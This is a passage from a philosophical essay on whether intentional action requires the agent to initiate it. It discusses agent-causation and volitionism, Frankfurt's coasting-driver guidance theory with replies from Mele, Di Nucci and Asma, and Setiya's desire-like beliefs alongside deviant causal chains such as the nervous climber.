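A standard theorist will doubt that the agents in such cases lack a relevant attitude, since people often act on attitudes they don't notice. Davidson describes a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without thinking about it. On his view, the cook acts intentionally if he would have reasoned that way had he been aware of his attitudes. The man at the bus stop may likewise have had some faint wish to move. But the standard theorist should have evidence for this wish beyond the fact that the theory requires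 it.

Benjamin Libet's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, studied movements that come close to being done for no reason. Libet asked participants to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and he recorded the readiness potential, a brain signal that precedes intentional movements. It appeared about 350 milliseconds before the conscious urge. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate such movements, though most philosophers who have discussed his work deny that this follows. Aaron Schurger and colleagues later proposed a model in which random fluctuations in neural activity determine when a person moves if the person has no reason to choose one moment over another. Libet's participants did have a reason to move at some point, since they had agreed to. But if the model is right, the timing, which was the most spontaneous feature of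 their movements, came from random fluctuations, and this gives little support to the view that spontaneous action involves a special power of the agent.

The experience of acting also offers some support for this view. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan describes a reason to think that this experience could be accurate only if we had a kind of control quite different from causation by mental states. He presents this as a problem, because the experience might be an illusion. The experience is therefore better at explaining why agent-causation is attractive than at showing that it exists.

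The main objection to agent-causation is that it names the agent's causing without explaining it. Schlosser sets out most parts of this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. C. D. Broad argued that agent-causation leaves the timing of the effect unexplained. If a man stands there for ten minutes before his finger moves, his existence alone cannot explain why it moved when it did. Davidson thought that citing the agent as the cause adds nothing to the statement that she acted. Schlosser objects that agent-causation cannot explain what the agent's control consists in.

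A supporter can reply that things have powers, which they exercise when conditions are right. Salt dissolves when it is put in water, and it isn't puzzling that the salt existed for years beforehand. But this reply makes it harder to maintain that agent-causation is irreducible. If the agent acts when certain conditions hold, and has her power because of certain properties, then those conditions and properties seem to be the causes. Randolph Clarke has raised an objection of this kind. The supporter can still say that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that philosophers who explain everything by causation between events have not explained that kind of causation either. This is a fair point about explanation in general, but it leaves unexplained how a movement that an agent causes differs from one that she does not.

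Volitions face a similar difficulty. Gilbert Ryle argued that if a movement needs an act of will to make it an action, that act of will needs another. Supporters of volitions reply that only bodily movements need a volition, since volitions are already acts. This stops the regress, but only by assuming what needed explaining. O'Connor and Clarke object that volitionists make the agent merely the one in whom the volition occurs, which is close to what critics say about the standard theory. And if volitions are events in the brain, as most philosophers now assume, it is hard to believe that they are entirely uncaused.

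Agent-causation and volitionism both support the movement reading, at least for bodily action, because on both views a movement is an action if it has the right kind of origin. They also support the capacity reading, because both trace agency to a power to begin things. Neither fits the same-state reading as it stands, because a man who acts for no reason has no prior desire or intention that both starts his movement and makes it intentional. For a volitionist, though, the volition itself does something similar.

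### Steward and Brent on what happens after the start

According to the chapter by Jesús Aguilar and Andrei Buckareff in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, a major problem for views that locate agency in an act of will or in the agent as cause is that they do not account for how agents guide extended pursuits after starting them. A woman rowing across a lake, for example, has to keep guiding the boat until she reaches the far shore.

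Helen Steward's account fits such cases better. She holds that to act is to settle something that was open until then. While the rower is crossing, it is still open whether she will go on, turn back or drift, and she settles this by what she does at the time. Aguilar and Buckareff also describe agency as a power to settle whether something is the case. They prefer this to "a power to act" because people also exercise agency when they leave things undone.

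Steward also argues that actions are processes, and that a process is more than a chain of events. For example, it can be true that a rower was crossing a lake even if a storm forced her back and no crossing took place. Since carrying out a process requires guidance by the agent, Steward thinks that theories built on causation between events face a serious problem. Schlosser replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she overlooks the accounts of guidance that such theorists have already given. In response to a similar criticism, he also points out that the main supporters of the standard theory never located an agent's control in what comes before the action rather than in the causal process itself. The objection therefore needs an argument that those accounts fail, and the difference between processes and events does not establish that they do.

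If acting is settling things, it is hard to see why the agent must have started what she is doing. The pushed skier did not settle whether she would leave the top of the slope, but once she has her balance, she settles whether to go on and where to turn. On this account she seems to be acting the rest of the way down, which counts against the movement reading. That leaves the capacity reading, or a version of it in which the basic capacity is to settle things and starting them is one way of doing so.

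Brent gives starting a larger role. Most supporters of agent-causation defend it as part of a theory of free will, but he defends it as an account of bodily action. His central notion is effort, which he treats as something physical that the agent does rather than an act of will. On his account, effort starts, sustains and controls a movement. Someone lifting a heavy object, for example, exerts effort to get it off the ground, keeps exerting it to keep the object moving as her muscles tire, and controls how fast it rises by exerting more or less.

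Brent says that whenever you make your body move, you play a causal role in all three. He therefore keeps initiation and adds guidance to it, and his view supports the movement reading. He can also say more than O'Connor about what it is for an agent to cause something, since effort is familiar and comes in degrees. An opponent can still ask why exerting effort is itself something the agent does, and Brent again answers that she has an irreducible power to do it.

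On this account, the agent starts the activity of her own muscles. The skier begins to exert effort when she catches her balance, and from then on she can meet Brent's condition for each movement of her body, though she never started the slide. Slowed breathing is a harder case, because a woman's chest muscles are already at work before she notices her breathing. When she slows it, she controls the breathing and perhaps sustains it, but she did not start it. Brent could deny that the breathing becomes her action, or he could say that the slower breathing is a new activity that begins with her effort. The second reply would mean that almost any exercise of control includes starting something.

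## Frankfurt's view that guidance is what makes a movement an action

Long before Brent combined starting a movement with guiding it, Harry Frankfurt argued that guidance makes a movement an action, however the movement began. *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978) contrasts what an agent does with what merely happens to him. On the usual view, as Frankfurt describes it, a bodily movement is an action because it has the right kind of cause, and philosophers disagree about which kind that is. Frankfurt accepts that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but he denies that they need a particular kind of causal history to be actions.

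### What happens during the movement

Suppose a woman's arm rises twice, once because she is hailing a taxi and once because of a spasm. If only their causes determine whether the movements are actions, the two could be exactly alike while they last. Frankfurt argues that, on this causal theory, when she hails the taxi she would have to rely on her understanding of how the movement came about to know that she is raising her arm. He finds this odd because she seems to know it from what is going on at the time.

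This argument is not decisive. Many things are what they are because of their history. A dent in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, even if the wind could make a dent of the same shape. A causal theorist can also say that the woman knows she is raising her arm because she knows what she intends.

Another of Frankfurt's complaints is harder to answer. He says that a person who is acting is "in touch" with the movements of her body in a way that she is not when they merely happen. A theory that mentions only earlier causes allows that she could lose all connection with her body just as her action begins. This happens to Davidson's nervous climber, and Frankfurt thinks such deviant causal chains will provide counterexamples to any theory that defines action by its earlier causes.

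Not every causal theory is open to this complaint, though. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* question whether even Davidson held the kind of theory that Frankfurt attacks. They mention a swimmer who keeps swimming because she intends to cross the Channel, and who climbs into the boat if she drops that intention. Her intention is a sustaining cause, so a theory that appeals to it does describe what happens during the action.

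Frankfurt's complaint may also not affect the initiation requirement. If starting a movement comes before the action, his claim about causal history implies that an action does not need it. But a defender of initiation may say that the start is the first part of the action, as the first step is part of a walk. To show that an action can lack this part, Frankfurt would need an account of guidance and a case in which an agent guides a movement without starting it.

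### Movements that adjust to interference

Frankfurt begins with *purposive* movement, which an agent need not guide. He considers behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, and when the explanation of those adjustments differs from the explanation of the situation that prompts them.

In one example, a gust pushes two boats off course, and both return. The first returns because an autopilot turns the rudder. The gust explains the error and the autopilot explains the correction, so the boat's movement is purposive. The second returns only because the gust changes direction and blows it back. The wind explains both the error and the correction, so the boat's return is luck. In purposive behaviour, an independent mechanism is ready to correct errors, and its readiness tends to ensure that the behaviour is completed.

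A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns. This movement is purposive, because a mechanism controls how far it goes. But the person does not widen her pupils, because the mechanism guides them and, Frankfurt says, she cannot be identified with it. A purposive movement is therefore an action only if the guidance is the agent's own. Frankfurt says little about what makes guidance the agent's own, which later psychological accounts try to explain.

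When an agent does guide her movements, a mechanism is at work too. Frankfurt says that when we act, the mechanism's activity *is* our guidance, and that we do not normally guide this activity itself. Guiding is therefore not a further action that needs guidance of its own.

Frankfurt also applies the contrast between doing something and undergoing it to animals. A spider moves its legs as it walks. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them, they might move in the same pattern, but the spider would not be moving them. Because the contrast is not limited to people, Frankfurt thinks a theory of action should not explain it by abilities that only people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what such animals do a "low-level" kind of active doing.

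The spider can also be used to argue against Davidson. If every action needs an intention behind it and spiders have no intentions, a spider's walk is not an action. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, and cites research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. If some spiders do have intentions, the argument fails for those spiders. The comparison with the strings doesn't depend on whether spiders have intentions.

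But the spider example also shows that Frankfurt is explaining action in general, and he does not think all actions are intentional in the strict sense of being more or less deliberate. The initiation requirement, by contrast, is about intentional action. Even if guidance is enough to make the walk something the spider does, an intentional action might need more.

### The driver who does nothing

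Frankfurt's best-known example is a man in a car coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car. The man is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never change them. Frankfurt holds that the car is still moving under the man's guidance, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

A driver coasting downhill can control the car without doing anything to it, which is standby guidance. Another car, whose driver has fainted, may roll down the same road at the same speed, and gravity explains the movement of both. But only the conscious driver would brake if a dog ran out. That difference depends on the drivers' states at the time, not on how the cars came to be moving.

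Frankfurt thinks the same is true of the body. The mechanisms that could correct a bodily movement may never have to act. The movement is still purposive, whatever caused it, because certain causes *would* affect it if something threatened its course. He therefore takes the example of the driver to show that an action needs no particular causal history.

The example shows that a person can guide a movement that something else is producing, but not that causal history is irrelevant. The driver is ready to brake because he has learned to drive and wants to arrive safely, and a causal theorist could say that these are the causes that matter.

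Frankfurt concludes only that the car moves under the driver's guidance. He defines an action as a bodily movement together with the agent's guidance of it, and the car is not part of the driver's body, so its movement does not fit his definition. Di Nucci goes further and counts the movement in such cases as an action.

Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, argues that Frankfurt may be open to his own criticism. Frankfurt objected that causal theories imply that actions and mere happenings are alike in themselves. But if a guiding mechanism monitors a movement without intervening, that movement may also be just like an unguided one. Frankfurt can still say that the difference is present at the time of the movement, but not that it is always in the movement itself.

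### Must the driver intend to coast?

Alfred Mele, who defends a causal theory, discusses the driver in *Passive Action* (1997) and calls him Al. He also discusses a sled rider who has no need to intervene and lets the sled take its course. According to Mele, Al could not be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about its motion. So it is natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, and to take this "because" as causal. Normally, he would not have coasted if he had not wanted to.

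The objection is easier to see if Al lacks this attitude. Suppose he is lost in thought and has no view about where the car is going, although he would brake if a loud enough noise roused him. It is doubtful that he is coasting intentionally.

Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that we *may* credit Al with an intention to coast, when he needs to show that we must. Perhaps Al intends only to get home. Coasting does not interfere with that, so he leaves the car alone. He does not intend to avoid coasting, but it does not follow that he intends to coast. Di Nucci also borrows Jing Zhu's point that even if Al must have the intention, it need not be a cause, since some philosophers think that reasons can explain actions without causing them.

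This reply works well against Davidson, who requires the agent's belief to be about the very thing he is doing intentionally, because an intention to get home is not about coasting. It is less effective against the weaker claim that Al needs some relevant aim, and Di Nucci allows that an intervention might require an intention to get home. Frankfurt's phrase "if necessary" also suggests that Al needs an aim, because an intervention is necessary only *for* something. Al's wish to get home determines when he should brake, just as the needs of the eye determine when a pupil should widen.

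So Mele is probably right that Al has some attitude relevant to what the car is doing. This weakens Frankfurt's case against causal theories, but it does not show that an agent must start its own actions, since Al may form his intention after the car has started rolling.

Mele also argues that an agent can coast intentionally without being ready and able to intervene. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, describes Mele's two examples. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse Al if he decided to intervene. Al is happy to coast and never decides to intervene, so the demon does nothing. Mele concludes that the coasting is Al's action although he was in no position to intervene. In the second, there is no demon, but Al has recklessly decided to coast no matter what happens and has no intention of intervening.

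The demon example is especially awkward for Frankfurt because in 1969 he used a similar story to argue that people can be morally responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that the 1969 argument and the guidance view are incompatible. Carter keeps the guidance view and rejects all examples like the demon, relying on work by Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward.

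Frankfurt may have a less drastic reply. Al may keep his ability to brake even though the demon would stop him from using it, just as a glass packed in foam remains fragile even though the foam would stop it from breaking. But to use this reply, Frankfurt would have to relax his requirement that the driver be in a position to intervene effectively.

Carter answers the case of the reckless driver by distinguishing two senses of "prepared". In the thick sense, a driver is prepared to intervene if he has a desire or intention to do so should the need arise, while in the thin sense he only has to be able to intervene. Carter prefers the thin sense. He imagines a suicidal Al who is determined to coast over a cliff but stamps on the brake when he sees his family standing across the road. This shows that Al was able to stop, but ability is not enough for guidance, because a passenger who could reach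 the handbrake is also able to stop the car and is not guiding it.

Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour suggests a better answer, since the adjustments it mentions keep the behaviour on course. Reckless Al won't stop the car coasting, but he would presumably steer round a fallen branch to keep it going. If so, he is prepared to intervene in the relevant sense. If he wouldn't even do that, he may be merely riding in the car.

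### The physiotherapist

Asma's review is mainly about later guidance theories by Zhu, Bill Pollard and Di Nucci. These philosophers want to explain why spontaneous and habitual behaviour, such as cheering a win or brushing one's teeth, is action even when no intention or belief-desire pair causes it. For Pollard and Di Nucci, an agent guides a movement only if she can directly stop it.

Asma imagines a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down, gripping it loosely enough that the patient could stop her. The patient can intervene, but the physiotherapist is the one moving the arm.

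Asma finds that the conditions guidance theorists have added do not exclude the case in which a physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down. Zhu suggests that the agent must also have an intention, though not one that causes the movement. But the patient might have such an intention while the physiotherapist moves her arm. Di Nucci suggests that we must be able to expect the agent to know, or find out, what she is doing, but the patient knows that her arm is going up and down.

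Asma also argues against Di Nucci's condition with an example from Kevin Falvey. A man means to make Irish Breakfast tea but spoons Darjeeling into the pot. If the tin has a clear label and he usually checks it, we can expect him to notice his mistake, and he could stop at once. But he is still not making Darjeeling intentionally.

Asma concludes that guidance theorists cannot exclude the physiotherapist unless they give intentions a causal role, which would make their theory a version of the causal theory. She prefers Anscombe's approach, which she thinks better explains how actions differ in themselves from mere movements.

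The physiotherapist case refutes the claim that being able to stop a movement is enough to make it one's action. Frankfurt also requires the agent to be ready to make adjustments that keep the movement going. Most patients would let the arm drop if the physiotherapist's hand slipped, but an eager patient might be ready to lift it herself. She seems to meet Frankfurt's condition, yet the physiotherapist is moving her arm as long as the hand doesn't slip.

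Di Nucci might say that when another person moves a patient's body and the patient stands ready to intervene, both of them are moving it. He discusses a gunman whose shot an invisible superhero stands ready to correct, and suggests that if it needs no correction, both may have guided the shot and both may have killed the victim intentionally. It is hard to say the same about a patient whose muscles are slack, so standby guidance does not seem to be enough when another person is actively producing the movement.

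Asma's dilemma matters less to the dispute about initiation. A guidance theorist who accepts that intentions are causes can no longer hope to replace causal theories, but can still deny that the agent has to start the movement.

### Coasting, or failing to brake

Di Nucci also argues against Mele by treating coasting as an omission, since Al does not brake or grab the wheel. He compares Al with Carolina Sartorio's example of a bystander who does not jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that the bystander's *not* forming an intention to jump in explains why he stays out better than an intention not to jump in does. If the same is true of Al, he coasts because he does not form an intention to brake or grab the wheel, and Mele is wrong to cite an intention as the cause.

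This argument may hurt Di Nucci's position more than it helps. If Al merely omits to brake, it is no longer clear that he is performing an action, so the example gives little support to the view that guidance makes a movement an action.

An example from James Rachels's work on euthanasia makes the problem worse. A man who wants his young cousin dead finds the boy face down in the bath after a fall. He stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his help. Because the man is pleased with how things are going and is ready and able to correct their course, his relation to the drowning is much like Al's relation to the rolling car. Yet most people would say that he let the boy drown, not that he drowned him. Whether he is just as much to blame, as Rachels thought, is a separate question.

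Frankfurt could answer that he is concerned with movements of the agent's own body, and the drowning is not one of them. But the car's movement is not one either, so this answer would also rule out the coasting driver as an example of action.

A more promising answer is that coasting is usually part of driving. The driver steered onto the hill and will steer off it at the bottom. He is still driving in between, just as a pianist is still playing a piece during a bar's rest. On this view, coasting can be part of an action because of what the driver does before and after it. A driver who never touches the controls does nothing of this kind, so it seems more accurate to say that he let the car roll. He may have done so on purpose, but that makes it an intentional action only if deliberate omissions are actions.

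### Who released the brake?

How the car started rolling makes no difference in Frankfurt's example, but it is crucial for the initiation requirement. If the driver released the brake himself, he started the coast, and a defender of the requirement can accept everything Frankfurt says about the rest of it. The driver began an action and continued it by staying ready to intervene, so this version shows at most that an agent need not keep producing a movement once he has started it.

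Now suppose the driver is reading a map in his parked car when a van nudges it and it starts to roll. He sees that the road is clear and leads towards his house, and he lets the car go on, with his hands near the wheel. On Frankfurt's account, the car is moving under his guidance, just as it would be if he had released the brake. If he is also coasting home intentionally, he is intentionally doing something he did not start, and the movement reading of the initiation requirement is false. But this is also the version in which he seems most clearly to be letting something happen, because he did not set the car moving and has done nothing to it since.

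If the driver steered round two bends and slowed down for a cat, it would be much more natural to say that he was driving home. But someone who thinks agents must start their own actions could reply that he started each turn of the wheel, and the case would then depend on whether such corrections count as starting something new. Frankfurt didn't need to pursue this, because he was arguing against causal theories, and a driver who had released the brake himself would have suited his argument equally well.

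## Setiya's argument that guidance without initiation can be enough

Kieran Setiya has a reason for separating guidance from initiation that Frankfurt did not need. He wants to explain why people who act for reasons have beliefs about what they are doing, and his explanation makes such a belief a cause of the action. But the belief seems to come too late to start the action.

Setiya presents the theory in Part One of *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), a book mainly about ethics. According to Majors's review, also called *Reasons without Rationalism*, Setiya thinks that people have reason to do what a person of good character would do. His opponents, whom he calls rationalists, hope to derive the standards of good practical reasoning from the nature of practical thought alone. Setiya replies that acting for a reason involves too little to yield such standards, so he needs a theory of action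 that assumes as little as possible. Part One revises and expands *Explaining action* (Setiya 2003), which argues that someone who acts for a reason takes it to explain her action but need not think that it justifies the action.

### The belief that comes with acting

Anscombe observed that people normally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. If we ask a woman why she is tapping the table and she sincerely answers that she wasn't aware of tapping it, she wasn't tapping it intentionally.

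Knowledge is too much to require, though. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that he is pressing hard enough. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Setiya therefore adopts a weaker principle, which he calls *Belief*. When someone acts intentionally, there must be something she is intentionally doing, not merely trying to do, that she believes she is doing. The man meets this condition because he believes that he is writing.

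Setiya later weakened the principle again. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) quotes a version in which it can be enough that the agent is more confident that he is doing the thing than he would otherwise be. This allows for a patient with a numb arm who clenches her fist under a blanket without being sure it has closed.

Setiya thinks that Belief is a necessary truth and that something about acting for a reason must explain it. Many philosophers hold that a person who acts for a reason sees something good in what she does. This view does not explain Belief, because a woman can see a lot of good in a walk without believing that she is taking one. It seems that she can also want fresh air and believe that a walk would provide it without believing that she is taking one. Sinhababu disagrees, and argues that a theory on which intentions consist of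 desires and beliefs can explain Belief. If he is right, there is less need for the special mental state that Setiya introduces.

### A belief that moves the agent

Setiya begins with the idea of *taking* something as one's reason. In his example, someone goes for a walk because the weather is fine. She knows that the weather is her reason, and this reason also moves her to walk. Setiya holds that her knowledge and her motivation are a single state, which he calls a *desire-like belief*. This state represents it as true that she is walking for this reason and, like a desire, causes her to walk.

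Setiya then has to say exactly what the walker believes. If she believes that she is walking *for the reason that* the weather is fine, the theory uses the idea of acting for a reason to explain acting for a reason. To avoid this circle, Setiya makes the belief about psychological causes: she believes she is walking because she believes the weather is fine. But a man may notice that he is eating quickly because he believes his brother will take the last potato, and yet not take this as his reason. Setiya therefore adds the word "hereby". The walker believes that she is *hereby* walking because she believes the weather is fine, which means that she counts the belief that she is hereby walking among the causes of her walking. It follows that she believes she is walking, as the principle requires.

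In *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, Silverstein (2010) doubts that this explains as much as it seems to. Beliefs do not usually bring about what they represent. A man's belief that he is digesting his lunch does nothing for his digestion. According to Silverstein, calling a belief "desire-like" only redescribes the power that needs explaining. Setiya answers that these beliefs are intentions, a distinctive kind of state, but Silverstein thinks this names the power without explaining it. He prefers David Velleman's theory, on which people have a standing drive to understand their own behaviour. A woman who believes that she is out walking to enjoy the weather then has a motive to carry on, since stopping would make her behaviour harder to understand. Setiya considers the drive unnecessary. He also has a strategic reason to avoid it, because a rationalist could try to derive standards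 of reasoning from an aim that all actions share.

The word "hereby" raises a further problem. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, compares it with its use in "I hereby declare you married", where the words take effect as they are spoken. He infers that the walker would have to think the "hereby" in some sense while she walks. Setiya denies that the state must be felt or conscious, but Browne finds it unclear how an unconscious belief could make itself true in this way. Setiya's position is easier to accept if the belief only has to keep the walk going. Her mind will wander during an hour's walk, but the belief can remain in the background and affect what she does at a fork in the path.

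### A belief that comes too early

Suppose the woman is still in her armchair and the desire-like belief gets her to her feet. The belief must then exist before she starts walking. But she is not walking yet, so the belief is false, and she would have to be wrong about what she is doing in order to start doing it.

In a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlosser credits Setiya with the claim about guidance, citing pages 57–58 of the book, but gives only the conclusion. The argument below is one possible reconstruction from the rest of Setiya's theory.

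1. Someone who acts for a reason has a desire-like belief that she is hereby doing the thing because of some further belief.
2. This desire-like belief makes her action intentional by helping to cause it.
3. The belief is true only when she is already doing the thing.
4. If the belief had to start the action, it would have to exist earlier and would at first be false.
5. People can act intentionally without first having a false belief about what they are doing.
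6. Therefore the belief does not have to start the action. It can make the action intentional by guiding it once it is under way.

This fits Silverstein's account of the book. He says that, for Setiya, taking something as my reason for an action presupposes that I am already performing it. On his reading, the theory describes what happens while someone acts, not how the action comes about.

On this reconstruction, Setiya derives the claim about guidance from a theory he supports on other grounds, not from intuitions about unusual cases such as the pushed skier. This is an advantage if intuitions about such cases conflict, but it also means that someone who rejects desire-like beliefs has no reason to accept the conclusion.

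The fourth step is open to challenge even if the theory is correct. One might say that the walker first believes that she is *going to* walk. Setiya's entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses intentions for the future, such as a man's intention to write a review of a book he has not yet opened. A belief about the future can be true before the action begins, and it could cause the walker to get up from her chair. Setiya can accept this and say that once she sets off, a belief about what she is doing now has to replace it.

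People also say "I'm going for a walk" when they have only one shoe on. If the walk is already under way in this loose sense, the belief can be true before the first step. But this does not work for a simple action such as lifting a finger, which people normally do without preparation.

A more general challenge is that a cause and its effect may be simultaneous. When someone says "I promise", her words make themselves true as she says them. The walker's belief might likewise begin at the same moment as her action, and so start the action without ever being false.

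Setiya does not avoid these complications by saying that the belief only guides, because the belief is also about why the person is acting. Suppose a sleepwalker wakes up halfway along a corridor and decides to carry on to the kitchen because she believes there is water there. From the first moment, she correctly believes that she is walking. She also believes that she is walking because of her belief about the water, but at that moment this belief has not yet affected a single step. If causes must come before their effects, part of what she believes is briefly false even though the belief only guides her. If causes and effects can be simultaneous, the same belief could have started a walk without being false, so timing alone does not decide between starting and guiding.

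Giving up the claim that the belief starts the action still helps Setiya. The principle he set out to explain concerns only the belief that one is doing something. The woman in the armchair would be wrong to believe that she is walking, but the sleepwalker really is walking and is at most wrong about why.

In a later collection of essays, Setiya defends a causal theory based on *knowledge in intention*, which is knowledge of one's own action that goes beyond any prior evidence and depends on knowing how to perform the action. This explains why the walker does not need to check her legs to know that she is walking. It does not solve the timing problem, because nobody can have this knowledge before she is walking.

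### Guidance as sustained causation

Setiya defines guidance as the *sustained causation* of a process towards a goal. He applies the idea to *basic actions*, which a person does directly and not by doing something else. When a woman raises her hand to wave, her desire to raise it continues to guide the movement until the hand is up. Setiya admits that there is no adequate theory of such causation. He thinks he can still rely on the notion because sustained causation also occurs in purposive behaviour that is not intentional, so the notion does not depend on the idea of intentional action.

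In Setiya's description of the ordinary case, one desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it. The claim on pages 57–58 goes further, since it covers guidance without initiation.

For non-basic actions, Setiya also requires the agent to have a plan for doing the thing by means of some basic action. She does it intentionally if she does it in accordance with that plan. This is the usual answer to Chisholm's case of the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle.

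This condition also deals with an example that Browne takes from Sebastian Rödl. A person wants to lose weight and becomes so anxious about it that she loses weight. Her desire sustains the process throughout, but she is not losing weight intentionally. Browne notes that Setiya can explain why, since losing weight is not a basic action and she is not doing it according to her plan.

The plan condition does not specify who must begin the process. The skier plans to reach the bottom by shifting her weight, and if she gets there that way, the condition allows that she does so intentionally even though someone else pushed her. But the basic actions in her plan are the shifts of weight, and she seems to have started each of those. The plan condition therefore supports the claim that she can intentionally complete a descent she did not start, but it does not show that she can do so without starting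 anything.

### Freud's inkstand

Setiya does not think that every movement a desire guides is intentional. He discusses an example that Velleman took from Freud, who disliked an inkstand that did not match his new desk and later swept it to the floor with what he called "peculiar and remarkable clumsiness". Freud concluded that he had wanted a matching inkstand and had believed his sister would buy him one if he broke the old one, but he did not break it intentionally.

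According to Setiya, this is not a deviant causal chain, because the desire to break the inkstand guided Freud's arm. Browne finds it hard to see what "guided" means here. Someone pursuing a goal normally tries again if he fails, but we do not imagine Freud inspecting the inkstand and stamping on it if it has survived. Browne allows that the desire may have guided the single sweep of his arm, or that a run of similar accidents might reveal an unconscious aim. Browne's doubt about the example is fair, but Setiya needs only the more modest claim that the hidden desire directed this one sweep towards the inkstand. If it did, Freud's movement was guided without being an intentional action.

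Freud's desire presumably set his arm moving as well. If so, a desire can both start and guide a movement without making it intentional, and adding initiation to guidance would not solve the problem. For Setiya, Freud lacked the desire-like belief that he was breaking the inkstand in order to get a new one. Setiya therefore needs to claim that guidance is enough when it comes from the attitude of taking something as one's reason.

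Browne argues that even this attitude can be misleading. He imagines a man who applies for a position of authority because he enjoys telling people what to do. The man prefers to think he is applying because he is the best-qualified candidate, and he would not apply if he could not think so. His belief that this is his reason helps to cause his application, so he seems to have exactly the state that Setiya describes. Yet his real reason is the pleasure of giving orders. The example is a serious problem for Setiya's account of what a person's reason is. It matters less for the question about initiation, since the man is applying intentionally either way.

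Requiring a belief about one's own motives also makes Setiya's claim much narrower than Frankfurt's, which covered the walking spider. The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) makes this point with Anscombe's example of a cat that crouches and creeps forward with its eyes on a bird. We naturally say that the cat is stalking the bird on purpose, but it presumably has no beliefs about which of its beliefs are causing its behaviour. Setiya must then say either that ordinary speakers are wrong about cats or that he is using "intentional" in a special sense.

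One reader of the post suggested that Setiya could treat the desire-like belief as a mark of full-blooded intentional action and set a lower standard for cats. He could, but the lower standard might well be guidance by a desire, and Freud's arm would meet it. Setiya has a better defence against the weaker complaint that his theory denies that cats do anything. In a passage Browne quotes, Setiya distinguishes acting for a reason from simply doing something, which he thinks even an inanimate object can do. A cat can therefore stalk a bird without acting for a reason in his sense, though this does not answer the complaint about the word "intentional".

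### The trembling climber

The inkstand example shows that guidance needs the right attitude behind it. Browne argues that Setiya has also failed to say what guidance is, using new versions of Davidson's nervous climber. Browne's climber dwells on the thought of dropping his partner, rather than taking sudden fright. Noticing that he is dwelling on it upsets him, so he begins to tremble and gradually loses his grip. The thought causes the trembling and sustains it until the rope slips through his hands, but he does not let go intentionally.

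This shows that a mental state can sustain a movement without guiding it. It is less clear that it refutes Setiya, who speaks of sustained causation *towards a goal*. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, he would have kept trembling in the same way, and his movements would not have adjusted to free it. Browne agrees that a series of movements must be unified in the pursuit of an end, but he doubts that Setiya can explain this without assuming the idea of acting for a reason. Frankfurt's example of the pupils suggests that Setiya might be able to, since we can describe how pupils adjust without supposing that anyone is acting for a reason.

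Another of Browne's examples suggests that Setiya couldn't avoid the problem by pointing out that the climber lacks the desire-like belief, because even the right attitude has to cause the movement in the right way. Suppose a woman decides to lie down because she thinks it will soothe her headache. She gets up to do so, trips, and ends up lying on the floor. She is lying down because of her intention to lie down, but she is not carrying out that intention.

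Setiya had already made two further suggestions about what the right way is. One, in the 2007 book, is that a mental state causes another non-deviantly if the person is disposed to make that transition and the disposition is operating. This excludes flukes, but as Browne points out, a climber might be so nervous that thoughts of this kind regularly loosen his grip. He would then have a reliable disposition but would still be dropping people by accident.

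In a 2009 reply to Michael Bratman and Michael Smith, Setiya adds a condition of *proportionality*, an idea he takes from Stephen Yablo. A cause is proportional to its effect if it contains the detail the effect depends on and no more. For example, if a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a red square, the proportional cause is the redness, because the pigeon would have pecked at a red circle too. Setiya proposes that a transition is non-deviant only if the person is disposed to respond to that specific mental state and does not respond to it merely as one example of something more general. The nervous climber appears to fail this test, because any thought of harming someone would have unnerved him, not just this one about a rope.

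Browne changes the story so that it meets the new condition. Suppose the climber once had an accident on this rock face, with this partner and this equipment. Now only the thought of loosening his hold on this rope, in this place, makes him tremble. The specific content of the thought matters, so the cause is proportional, but he still does not let go intentionally. Schlosser proposes a similar solution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he suggests that a deviant effect is not due to the content of the mental state. Browne's climber seems to be a problem for this proposal too, because the content of his thought is what unnerves him.

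Browne concludes that no such condition can work unless it takes into account what the agent's belief gives him reason to do, which Setiya deliberately leaves out. Setiya allows that someone could decide to drink coffee because he loves Sophocles, if he has the corresponding disposition. These failures do not show that every such condition will fail, and goal-directed adjustment still looks more promising than either dispositions or proportionality. But Setiya still lacks a complete account of the guidance he says is sufficient.

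Setiya has argued elsewhere that the problem of deviant causation must have a solution. If a woman acts for the reason that it is raining, she must be acting because she believes that it is raining, and Setiya thinks that only a causal theory can explain such necessary connections. Wolfson (2016), in *Setiya on reasons and causes*, replies that an opponent can argue in the other direction that if the problem has no solution, some non-causal theory must be able to explain the connections.

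None of this helps the defender of initiation. In Davidson's original example, a thought *started* the loosening of the climber's grip in the wrong way, so anyone who says an action must start in the right mental state also has to deal with deviant chains.

### What started the walk

Even if the timing argument succeeds, its conclusion concerns only one mental state, the desire-like belief. Something still made the woman in the armchair get up. Perhaps she decided at breakfast to go out at noon, or suddenly felt like some air. On the standard theory, either would count as her starting the walk, which the desire-like belief could then guide. The argument therefore counts against the same-state reading of the initiation requirement, on which the state that makes an action intentional must also start it, but not against the movement reading, on which the agent must have started the movement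 somehow.

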